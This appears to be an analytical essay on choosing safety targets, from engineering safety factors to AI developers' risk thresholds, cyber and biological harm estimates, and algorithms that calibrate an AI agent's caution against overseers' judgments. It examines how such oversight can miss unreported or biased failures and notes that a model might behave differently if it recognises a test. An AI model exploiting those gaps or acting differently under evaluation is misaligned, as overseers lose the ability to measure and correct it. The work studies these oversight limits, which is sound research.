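Committees sometimes admitted how much they didn't know. A British panel wrote in *Code Servicing Panel on Rationalisation of y-Factors* (1979) that separate safety factors would need a good deal of research before they had a sound basis. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) still asked how much of the subject is science and how much is "black art". It points out that engineers calculate loads and stresses to a hundredth of a percent and then add a margin of 50 to 100 percent.

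Beal made a more general argument against lowering safety factors in 1995. He compared lowering them to tiptoeing towards the edge of an overgrown cliff, where the first steps are safe but nobody knows exactly where the edge is. A building may stand for years before it has to carry its full design load, so a committee that cut the factor too far might not find out until engineers had designed many thousands of buildings to the new rule. The savings also shrink with each cut, because the size of a beam increasingly depends on other requirements, such as limits on how far it may bend.

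Beal's argument is a strong reason for caution, even on a committee that represents many interests, because all the members have the same few years of experience to go on. It also weakens the roofers' argument in 2016, since a period without failures is weak evidence of how roofs would perform in a rare storm. But it doesn't help anyone work out how small a margin can safely be. A committee that always followed it would never reduce any margin, even for brick walls with a β of 7.4.

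Committees have also been reluctant to publish the risks they accept. In 1978 the European concrete committee proposed a table of failure probabilities over fifty years. They ranged from 1 in 1,000, where a collapse would endanger hardly anyone and cost little, to 1 in 10 million, where it would endanger more than ten people and cost a great deal. The committee also proposed an upper limit:

failure probability < acceptable personal risk per year × working life / number of people in danger

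It took the acceptable risk as 1 in 100,000 a year. For a building that lasts fifty years and has ten people in danger, the limit is therefore 5 in 100,000. Calgaro and Gulvanessian report that the committee left the table out of its 1990 model code because it seemed too sensitive.

France at the time valued a life at €0.6 million, a figure they consider low, and the codes demanded very high reliability by that measure. They reject lowering the required reliability to match, because more people would die and public opinion "would definitely not accept this". They are probably right, but they cite no survey of public opinion.

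## Choosing the target for an AI system

Someone has to decide how much failure or harm is acceptable before a conservatism parameter can be calibrated. The four engineers of 1980 set their target to match existing practice. JCSS balanced the cost of safety against the harm it prevents. Aviation and nuclear regulators publish limits. AI developers could use any of these approaches, but most have so far set limits on what a model can do instead of on how much harm it may cause.

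### Matching accepted practice

A developer who wants to match accepted practice chooses a baseline and requires the AI system to be no worse. European transport regulators have a rule of this kind, called GAMAB after the French for "globally at least as good". It forbids a new system from being more dangerous than the existing state of the art (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025).

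If an AI system takes over a job from people, the obvious baseline is how well those people did it. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares the system directly with the process it replaces, because an organisation often can't measure the true error rate of either. The outcomes may take years to appear, and people may never have checked a long-standing process that everyone assumes is safe.

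An AI system with the same error rate as humans may not cause the same amount of harm. Suppose nurses on a telephone advice line miss 1 emergency in 1,000, and an AI system does the same. If the system is cheap enough to take ten times as many calls, it will miss ten times as many emergencies, although some of those callers would otherwise have had nobody to ask. Every copy of a model may also make the same mistake, while different nurses make different ones.

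A developer's previous model is a more convenient baseline because the developer can run the same tests on both. But the new model is then acceptable only if the old one was, and a few months of use may not have shown that it was.

The third possible baseline is the world without the system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk when nobody uses language models, which it estimates from historical rates, case studies and expert opinion. The risk that AI adds to this baseline is called marginal risk. The method doesn't apply in the same way to an AI system that escapes human control, because that risk doesn't exist without AI.

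This baseline is also becoming harder to observe. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, expect that researchers will struggle to find cyberattacks carried out without AI as attackers adopt it. One solution is to fix the baseline at a particular date. For example, OpenAI judges whether a model helps novices make biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, according to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

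### How a baseline of rivals can drift

Some developers also compare their models with competitors' models. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Under its policy of May 2025, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause, but required the company to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

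The reasoning is plausible for a terrorist who could use the other model, but Williams and colleagues point out that it holds only if the terrorist knows about that model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. It is much weaker for accidents, because more people will receive dangerous medical advice if two companies' models give it instead of one.

A baseline that moves with the industry can also let risk grow without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose every developer may release a model that adds up to 10 percent to the risk from available models. After ten releases that each add the full 10 percent, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times its original level, and after 25 it is almost 11 times. If the rule capped risk at 10 percent above the original level, the second of these releases would break it.

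*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth for this reason, and calls the practice a "slippery slope" for models with open weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can take them back once a developer publishes them. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

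The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) defends comparison with existing models, on the grounds that a new open model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already do cheaply with other tools. That is true of a single release, but the framework also acknowledges that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections.

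The engineers of 1980 avoided such drift by turning existing practice into a fixed β, so one firm's weaker buildings would not have lowered the standard for everyone else. An AI developer could similarly measure the risk from a model that people broadly accept and keep that figure as the limit for later models. But nobody has measured most of these risks, and people may have accepted a model without knowing its risks.

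### Balancing cost against harm

JCSS recommends more reliability where a failure would do more damage and less where safety is expensive. Its targets, which it calls tentative, are one-year values of β, with approximate failure probabilities in brackets.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
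| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Low | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

To classify the consequences, an engineer adds the direct cost of failure to the cost of construction and divides the sum by the cost of construction. A ratio below about 2 means minor consequences, as for a silo or a mast. Offices and flats usually fall between 2 and 5, and hospitals, theatres and main bridges between 5 and 10. If the ratio is above 10 and the damage is large in absolute terms, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built.

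The same ratio would put some AI systems in the table and others far outside it. A customer-service agent that cost $10 million to build and could lose $20 million has a ratio of 3, like an office building. A model that cost $1 billion and could contribute to $50 billion of damage has a ratio of 51. (Both systems are invented.)

JCSS allows a somewhat lower target for structures that will last less than about ten years. Applying this adjustment to AI would be risky. Companies replace most AI models in much less than ten years, but a model with open weights can do harm long after its developer has replaced it.

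The table is a summary of a calculation that a developer could also do directly. Suppose a system has three possible settings, and the total yearly cost of each is

lost usefulness + annual probability of failure × loss from a failure

| Setting | Lost usefulness | Annual probability of failure | Total cost if a failure loses 1,000 | Total cost if a failure loses 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 | 0.01 | 11 | 1,001 |
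| Middle | 2 | 0.001 | 3 | 102 |
| Strict | 4 | 0.0001 | 4.1 | 14 |

If a failure causes a loss of 1,000, the middle setting is best, because the strict setting would prevent only a further 0.9 of expected loss each year and would reduce usefulness by a further 2. If a failure causes a loss of 100,000, the strict setting is clearly best, because it prevents a further 90 of expected loss each year for the same reduction in usefulness.

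The developer needs only a rough estimate of the loss from a failure. The lenient setting is best if that loss is below about 111, the middle setting if it is between about 111 and 2,222, and the strict setting if it is higher. Two people who estimate the loss at 10,000 and 1 million would therefore both choose the strict setting.

The right target also depends on how much caution reduces usefulness. If each setting reduced usefulness ten times as much, the totals for a loss of 1,000 would be 20, 21 and 40.1, and the lenient setting would have the lowest total by a small margin. This is why the targets in the JCSS table are lower in the top row than in the bottom one. A developer who makes caution reduce usefulness less, for example by improving the safe fallback, should then choose a stricter target.

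The calculation is more sensitive to the failure probabilities. If the strict setting's true failure probability is 0.001, ten times the estimate, its total cost with a loss of 100,000 is 104, slightly worse than the middle setting's 102. An error of that size would not be surprising for a failure that has never happened.

Deciding what counts as a loss is harder still. JCSS says that optimisation works mainly when the losses are economic, and becomes controversial when lives are at stake. It suggests calculating the cost per life saved at each level of reliability and comparing this with similar systems. Similarly, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, think cost-benefit analysis suits AI poorly because many of the possible harms are uncertain, fall on the public and are hard to quantify.

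A developer could also get the sum wrong by counting lost usefulness, which affects its own customers and revenue, but leaving out the victims of a cyberattack, who may never have used the model. If it counts only what it would have to pay, it might treat a loss of 100,000 as a loss of 1,000 and choose the middle setting.

### Adopting an official limit

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this limit from 1988 guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year, a failure with exactly this probability would happen about once every 20 years.

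British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This principle gives operators a reason to keep reducing risk after they have met the upper limit, though critics call it vague and say that it can stifle innovation.

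An official limit for AI would need a unit for measuring risk, as aviation has the flight hour. A limit of one disaster per billion conversations would allow an average of one a day from a service that handles a billion conversations a day. A limit per model per year would allow a model with a thousand users to do as much harm as one with a billion.

The target would also need a definition of failure. An aircraft that can't land safely has clearly failed, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer contributed to a crime. California's law on advanced AI, SB-53, supplies part of a definition. It covers catastrophic risks, which include contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't specify how unlikely a developer must make such an event.

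At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments said they intended to identify the thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without safeguards, and 16 companies promised to set their own thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that there was still no set that everyone accepted. An AI developer therefore can't adopt an official limit, as an aircraft manufacturer can, and has to choose its own.

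### Limits on capability and limits on risk

Most developers have chosen capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes an ability that, once a model has it, requires the developer to add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks, for example, includes automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A risk threshold instead limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, Koessler and colleagues describe a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

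The same capability can carry very different risks. A model that can break into company networks is much more dangerous if anyone can use it than if only a hundred vetted security engineers can. The risk also depends on how many criminals want to use it and how quickly companies patch their software.

The 250-foot rule for examining cooling towers after Ferrybridge was something like a capability threshold. Height was easy to measure and had some connection with danger, but it did not measure a tower's probability of collapse or establish what probability was acceptable.

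Koessler and colleagues explain how a developer could derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then models how a capability could lead to harm. The capability threshold is the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable limit. The developer can use the same model to identify which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Engineers derived load factors from a target β in much the same way.

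Developers have mostly skipped the first step. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition to them.

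The thresholds often lack a safety margin too, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, because tests may miss what a model can do, users may find ways to make it more capable, and safeguards may fail. If tests underestimate a model's capabilities, a developer that waits for a test result at the threshold will add safeguards too late.

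### A common threshold for cyberattacks

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into common minimum standards. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they begin with expected harm:

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempted attacks in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm if it does. They calculate this for each kind of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences.

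For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack. They then estimate what would happen if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. These are four of the ten:

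| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords by phishing | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware in large organisations | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
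| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |

All ten add up to $67.9 billion a year. Nearly three quarters of this comes from common, fairly simple crimes such as phishing, not from the sophisticated attacks that companies' thresholds describe.

The total depends heavily on who can use the model.

| Access to the model | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion |
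| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, an amount taken from California's law. To get below it, safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5 percent of the harm that public access adds. A blocking threshold used alone would have to prevent that much, but the safety filters they assume prevent only about 42 percent.

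The comparison is loose. The law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up millions of small crimes over a year. Most of the inputs are also guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that the baseline would total $500 billion, and they have no measurements to support their estimates of the effects of filters or vetting. They also leave out AI's help to defenders. On the other hand, the calculation counts only extra attacks. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10 to 12 percent, that would add another $16 billion.

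The proposed threshold, which doesn't come from this calculation, would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with a fixed amount of computation. GPT-5.5 did this in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while none of the earlier models listed had done it. OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold for GPT-5.5 to cross, but Anthropic's policy had none for Mythos Preview. A shared test would have treated the two models alike.

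Using the study's own inputs, however, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year if the public had access to it. That is about 50 times the $1 billion benchmark, yet the proposed threshold would not apply to the model. Anterola and colleagues say that the threshold is based on the change from no completions to some, and would stand even if the dollar figures changed. It is therefore a capability threshold accompanied by a risk calculation, and nobody has calibrated it to a level of risk.

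Their rule for dealing with chance results doesn't work as intended either. To avoid reacting to a single lucky attempt, they would wait until the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. But the lower end of the interval they use, Clopper–Pearson, is above zero whenever there is at least one completion, so a single lucky attempt would be enough.

### Biological weapons and AI research

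For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence for a numerical estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that N is effectively zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is hypothetical. Researchers have almost nothing to check a biological estimate against, whereas they can compare a cybercrime estimate with reports from victims.

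Experiments help only a little in choosing the target. In a 2024 RAND study, teams that could use a language model produced attack plans that were not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. In Anthropic's trials, people wrote a laboratory protocol, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without a model. For Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, and Anthropic had set its warning level at 2. Anterola and colleagues caution that these trials were small and lacked confidence intervals, and that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test.

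Improving an attacker's written plan also might not make an attack much more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 2 chance of making a workable plan and a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing all the practical steps. A model that guaranteed a workable plan would double the overall probability of success, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. A model that made the practical steps ten times as likely to succeed would raise it to 1 in 2,000. Anterola and colleagues therefore want a threshold that depends on help with the practical stages, but the expert estimates needed to set it don't yet exist.

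One proposal uses a different method for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress could increase many kinds of harm at once. Its threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, as measured by a combined benchmark score. On the trend it used, Anthropic's models had improved by about 16 points a year. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, the rate was about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the trend, so Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold.

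Anterola and colleagues based this threshold on accepted practice. They looked for a level that all three companies' policies already implied, and took the least demanding one so that every company could agree to it. They don't estimate how much harm would follow from progress at four or six times the trend. They insist on measuring the trend over a fixed period, since otherwise steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline.

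### Discipline or false precision?

People who favour numerical targets mainly want companies to commit to them in advance. A company that has finished a model has a strong incentive to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues think a limit chosen beforehand makes that decision harder. Stelling and colleagues add that a company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders can't easily see what it is or notice when it rises.

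Numbers also let a developer compare different dangers. If it expresses the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, it can see whether it is spending too much on one and too little on the other. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want developers to describe how each harm could come about and to estimate the likelihood and severity of every route. Jackson and colleagues also support estimating risk, arguing that capability tests can't show whether a safeguard is strong enough for the threat.

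The main objection is that the numbers may look right when they are wrong. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different fields or divide up money. Koessler and colleagues concede that a numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. The motivated reasoning then happens in the calculation instead of the decision.

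According to Jackson and colleagues, methods from nuclear power and aerospace are of limited help because they rely on engineers listing in advance how a system might fail. General-purpose AI has too many uses for engineers to do this. The inputs to a risk model may also depend on one another. A model with 10 inputs has 45 pairs that could be related, but most current risk models treat all inputs as independent.

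The cyber study is a good example of the problem. Anterola and colleagues used the simulated network to estimate the chance of a successful attack on a large organisation, and got 0.60. When they instead multiplied estimates for each step of such an attack, they got 0.084. These two estimates of one input differ by a factor of seven, which a reader couldn't tell from the final $67.9 billion alone.

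An estimate needs to be more precise the closer it is to the limit. If the lower figure of 0.084 is right, public access would still add about $52 billion of harm a year. If the baseline is $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the original total falls to $13.6 billion. Both are far above the $1 billion limit, so on this model a rough estimate is enough to reject unrestricted public access. The estimate for vetted customers is $0.32 billion, but the harm would exceed the limit if vetting let through a little over three times as much as assumed. Nobody has measured how much vetting lets through, so we can't tell from this estimate whether access for vetted customers would stay under the limit.

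Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies set limits on risk, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds until risk estimates improve. This seems right for rare catastrophes, but it is more cautious than necessary for failures that happen often enough to measure, such as the violations in Overman and Bayati's experiments. For those, a developer can compare the target with the system's observed failure rate.

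## Setting the parameter when failures can be counted

When a system's failures are frequent enough to count, its developer can find a suitable setting without a risk model. The developer chooses a target failure rate, watches the results, and makes the system stricter if it fails more often than that. Overman and Bayati present an algorithm that does this automatically, and they prove a limit on its violation rate.

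### How the algorithm adjusts the weight

For each action, the system subtracts λ times a penalty from the action's usefulness, then takes the action with the highest result. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for the safe fallback.

Suppose the agent rates a software patch at 0.9 and the fallback at 0.3, and the patch has a penalty of 0.4. The system takes the patch if 0.9 − 0.4λ is more than 0.3, which is true when λ is below 1.5.

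Someone then reports whether the action caused a loss, and the algorithm updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe action, α is the target level, and η is the step size. If η is 0.3 and α is 5 percent, a failure raises λ by 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.285, and a safe action lowers it by 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel one failure, so λ stays level in the long run if 1 action in 20 fails.

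If the patch causes a failure when λ is 1.4, λ rises to 1.685, and the system would choose the fallback over a similar patch. After 13 safe actions, λ falls to 1.49, and the system would accept such a patch again.

### The limit on the violation rate

Adding up all the updates gives an exact relation:

violation rate = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (η × number of actions)

The violation rate can therefore stay well above the target only if λ keeps rising, which it can't do. Once λ reaches a certain level, λₛ, the system always takes the fallback, which causes no loss, so λ falls again. From this Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions

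violation rate ≤ α + ((λₛ − λ₀) / η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight. The fraction (λₛ − λ₀)/η is the number of steps between the starting weight and the level at which the system always takes the fallback. The 1 allows λ to overshoot that level by one step. Dividing by T spreads these extra failures over all the actions, so they matter less as time passes.

If λₛ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and the step size is 0.3, the system can have at most 11 failures beyond the 5 percent. Its violation rate is then at most 8.7 percent after 300 actions, 6 percent after 1,100 and 5.1 percent after 11,000. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses, because the proof doesn't assume that the future resembles the past.

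The extra failures can happen when, for example, one action always fails but its usefulness is 3 higher than the fallback's and its penalty is only 1. A system that starts with λ at 0 takes this action 11 times, which brings λ to 3.135. It then takes the fallback 10 times, until λ is 2.985, and tries the bad action again. From then on it fails once in every 20 actions. The algorithm meets its target but never identifies which action causes the failures, whereas a person who saw the action fail every time would forbid it.

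Starting with a strict setting avoids most of the early failures. If λ starts at λₛ, the allowance falls from 11 failures to 1. But the system then stays cautious for a long time, because λ takes 100 safe actions to fall from 3 to 1.5.

A larger step size also reduces the allowance, but it makes λ swing more after each result. A very small step size can be dangerous. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) introduced the update rule and tested it on a simulated robot crossing an area full of pedestrians, whose movements came from real video. The rule adjusted how much weight the robot gave to keeping its distance from people. With the three larger step sizes, the robot reached its destination in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With the smallest, the weight adapted too slowly and the robot hit someone. A robot with a fixed, very cautious weight avoided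 collisions but never reached its destination.

### What the experiments found

Overman and Bayati ran a test on 300 software problems in which some of the patches were deliberately unsafe. Ten overseers judged each patch, and each overseer saw only four randomly chosen files from the rest of the project.

| Target | Violation rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback only | 0.0% | 12.0% |
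| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No constraint | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rate followed the target closely, but the tradeoff at each target looks poor. With a target of 5 percent, the system accepted 15 unsafe patches and solved 43 problems, only 7 more than the fallback alone. At every target in the table, the unsafe patches it accepted outnumbered the additional problems it solved. If an unsafe patch does more harm than a solved problem does good, using the fallback throughout would have been better. Unsafe patches would presumably be much rarer in ordinary use, which would improve the tradeoff.

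Much of the system's caution came from taking the fallback. In a simpler version of the test, it took the fallback on 66.5 percent of problems when the target was 5 percent, and on 21.1 percent when the target was 20 percent.

The text-based games were shorter, with 100 actions in each of ten runs. In one game, targets of 5, 10 and 15 percent gave violation rates of 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 percent, and in another they gave 6.1, 8.2 and 12.0 percent. Overman and Bayati think 100 actions were too few for the early failures to average out at the strictest target. This is plausible, because with the step size of 0.1 used here, the violation rate exceeds the target by 1.2 percentage points if λ ends just 0.12 above its starting point.

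Caution lowered the average reward in the second game, from 435 without any constraint to 316 with a target of 5 percent and 250 with the fallback alone.

The number of overseers mattered less than one might expect. With GPT-5.4 as the main agent and a target of 5 percent, the violation rate was 7.1 percent with one overseer and 4.7 percent with ten. More overseers produce larger penalties, but the algorithm compensates with a lower weight.

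The algorithm also adapted to a sudden change. Overman and Bayati raised the share of problems with an unsafe patch from 20 to 80 percent after the first 100 problems, then lowered it again after the next 100. With a target of 5 percent, the violation rates in the three periods were 6.7, 6.1 and 3.8 percent. By comparison, a vote among the overseers, using a passing score fitted to all past results, had a violation rate of 18.2 percent in the middle period because the old results slowed its response.

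But keeping the violation rate steady does not necessarily keep harm low. In a small grid world, an agent walked towards a goal through cells that held many animals in summer and few in winter. A step that harmed animals counted as one failure, no matter how many it harmed.

| Agent | Harm in summer | Harm in winter | Cells visited in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 88 | 19 | 19 |
| Adjusted weight | 61 | 55 | 36 |

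The algorithm made the agent less cautious in winter because failures became less likely, and the agent then did almost three times as much harm as the one with the fixed weight. Overman and Bayati call this the correct trade-off, since the agent explored more and earned more reward. That is right if the agent is supposed to use its whole allowance of violations, but someone who wanted as little harm as possible would have preferred the fixed weight in winter.

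### Fixing the threshold in advance

A developer can instead choose the setting before release, using held-out data, which are labelled examples that played no part in building the system. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) describe how in *Conformal Risk Control*. The developer calculates the average loss on n examples at each possible threshold, then picks the least strict threshold for which

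n/(n + 1) × average loss + (largest possible loss)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term counts the next case as the worst possible. If every loss is 0 or 1, the rule becomes (failures + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 500 examples and a target of 5 percent, the developer needs the least strict threshold that produces at most 24 failures. The number of examples also limits how strict the target can be. Even with no failures, a target of 5 percent requires at least 19 examples, and a target of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999.

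The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. This expectation averages over all the sets of examples the developer might have drawn, so a threshold set from any one of them can miss the target. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to set a threshold for a model that outlines growths in the gut, aiming to miss 10 percent of each growth on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the model missed an average of 9.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many thresholds probably missed more than 10 percent.

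A developer who wants more assurance can require the true risk to be below the target with high probability. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which sets alarm thresholds for language models, notes that this leads to a stricter threshold and typically needs more labelled examples.

Overman and Bayati (2025) had used the fixed method themselves in *Conformal Arbitrage* to decide when a cheap language model should pass a question to a more accurate one. The cheap model answered alone only if it scored its top answer above all others by more than a threshold, which they set using 400 questions. The better model alone was right 83.3 percent of the time and cost 62 cents per 1,000 questions. When they allowed accuracy to fall by up to 5 percentage points, the combination was right 80.6 percent of the time and cost 52 cents. When they allowed a fall of up to 25 points, it was right 62.1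 percent of the time and cost 19 cents.

The two approaches rest on different assumptions.

| | Adjusting the weight during use | Fixing the threshold in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Past and future cases | Need not be alike | Must come from the same source, in no particular order |
| Losses | Someone must observe them after each action | The developer must know them for each example at every threshold |
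| Stricter settings | Only the strict end has to be safe | Loss must never rise as the setting gets stricter |
| Guarantee | Average over a long run | Expected loss on the next case |
| Failures needed for calibration | Happen to real users | Can come from tests or old records |

The assumption about past and future cases is the hardest for a fixed threshold to meet. A filter calibrated on last year's requests no longer has a guarantee once users change their habits or attackers learn what gets through.

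The assumption about stricter settings can fail too. In the earlier simulation of a car joining a busy highway, costs were higher under the strictest limit than under the next strictest. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in such cases their rule can miss its target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to these cases, but the guarantee is looser when a single example can change the result a lot.

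A developer can easily find a filter's loss at every threshold by applying each threshold to the same requests. Lekeufack and colleagues point out that for decisions in general, finding these losses requires working out what would have happened if the system had chosen differently. For an agent, this may require a simulator, since one different action early on can change every later situation.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) uses completed runs to set a threshold for tool-using agents, then monitors for signs that conditions during use have drifted from those runs. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, studied a similar problem for prediction sets, which are lists or ranges meant to contain the right answer. If the threshold is updated with a constant step size, it never settles, even when the data are stable. They prove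 that an algorithm can be about as steady as a fixed threshold on stable data and still meet its long-run target on any data, provided its long-run error shrinks no faster than 1/√T after T predictions, which would be about 1 percentage point after 10,000.

### Unseen losses and unsafe fallbacks

The algorithm controls only reported failures. If it holds these at 5 percent but the reviewer misses one failure in five at random, the true violation rate is 6.25 percent. If the reviewer never recognises a certain kind of failure, the algorithm does not limit how often that kind occurs. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the reports matter less over time, but a consistent bias can shift the violation rate permanently.

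In the games, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the player and the reviewer, and it used the benchmark's categories to decide which actions were violations. The reported rates therefore include only the violations that Sonnet 4.5 recognised.

Checking only some of the actions leaves a wide range of possible violation rates. If an auditor checks 400 of 1,000 actions and finds 20 failures, the true rate could be anything from 2 percent, if all the unchecked actions were safe, to 62 percent, if they all failed. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a similar result for predictions whose outcomes are only sometimes revealed. Choosing the 400 actions at random avoids most of this problem, because the 5 percent failure rate among them is then a reasonable estimate for all 1,000.

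Late reports also loosen the bound. If a loss can take up to D further actions to be discovered, the bound allows D more failures. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and whose failures take a week to discover could have 7,000 more failures than the basic bound permits. These could add more than 1 percentage point to the violation rate until the agent had taken 700,000 actions, which would take almost two years.

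Overman and Bayati assume that the fallback never causes a loss, but the update rule also works if the fallback's average loss is only known to be no higher than the target. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) likewise assumes a known fallback whose risk is within the target. If refusing to answer did harm in 7 percent of cases and the target was 5 percent, λ would rise without limit, and the system would refuse everything and still miss its target.

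A developer can hide this problem through the definition of a loss. In the games, the fallback was the available action with the fewest violations, and only violations beyond that number counted as losses. The fallback's violation rate was therefore zero by definition, even when every available action involved theft. This judges the agent fairly, because it can't choose an option that doesn't exist, but it understates the harm to the victims.

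### What an average can hide

A system can meet its target while all its failures fall on the same people. Suppose 5 percent of users write in a language that the overseers can't read. If the system failed all of them and nobody else, its violation rate would still meet a 5 percent target. Counting failures separately for each group would reveal the problem, though each group's rate would be estimated from fewer cases.

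The robot's collision is another example. The robot's target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. In the run with the smallest step size, it averaged 3.3 metres but still hit someone.

Failures can also cluster in time. According to *conformalForecast* (2026), a forecasting software package, long-run accuracy does not imply accuracy in every shorter period. Under the update rule, the size of a cluster depends on how far λ can fall during quiet periods. In the software test, Overman and Bayati didn't let λ go below zero. With λₛ at 3, this floor would limit any run of consecutive failures to 11.

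Their general algorithm has no such floor. After 1,000 safe actions, λ could fall from 0 to −15. The penalty would then become a bonus, so the system would favour actions that the overseers score differently from the fallback. If danger then appeared, the system could fail 64 times in a row before λ returned to 3. The average failure rate would be 6.0 percent, still within the bound. A floor at zero prevents this and doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it only makes the system stricter.

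One could also require the failure rate to stay within the target at every moment, so that a good record later can't make up for a bad start. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, calculates how much extra caution this requires for prediction sets. With a target of 5 percent, no failure is allowed before the 20th prediction, so the first 19 must be as cautious as possible. Liu proves that even a system that knows all the probabilities exactly needs some extra caution, because chance alone can produce an early run of failures. The total extra caution grows much more slowly than the number of predictions, so it is probably acceptable for a system that runs for a long time.

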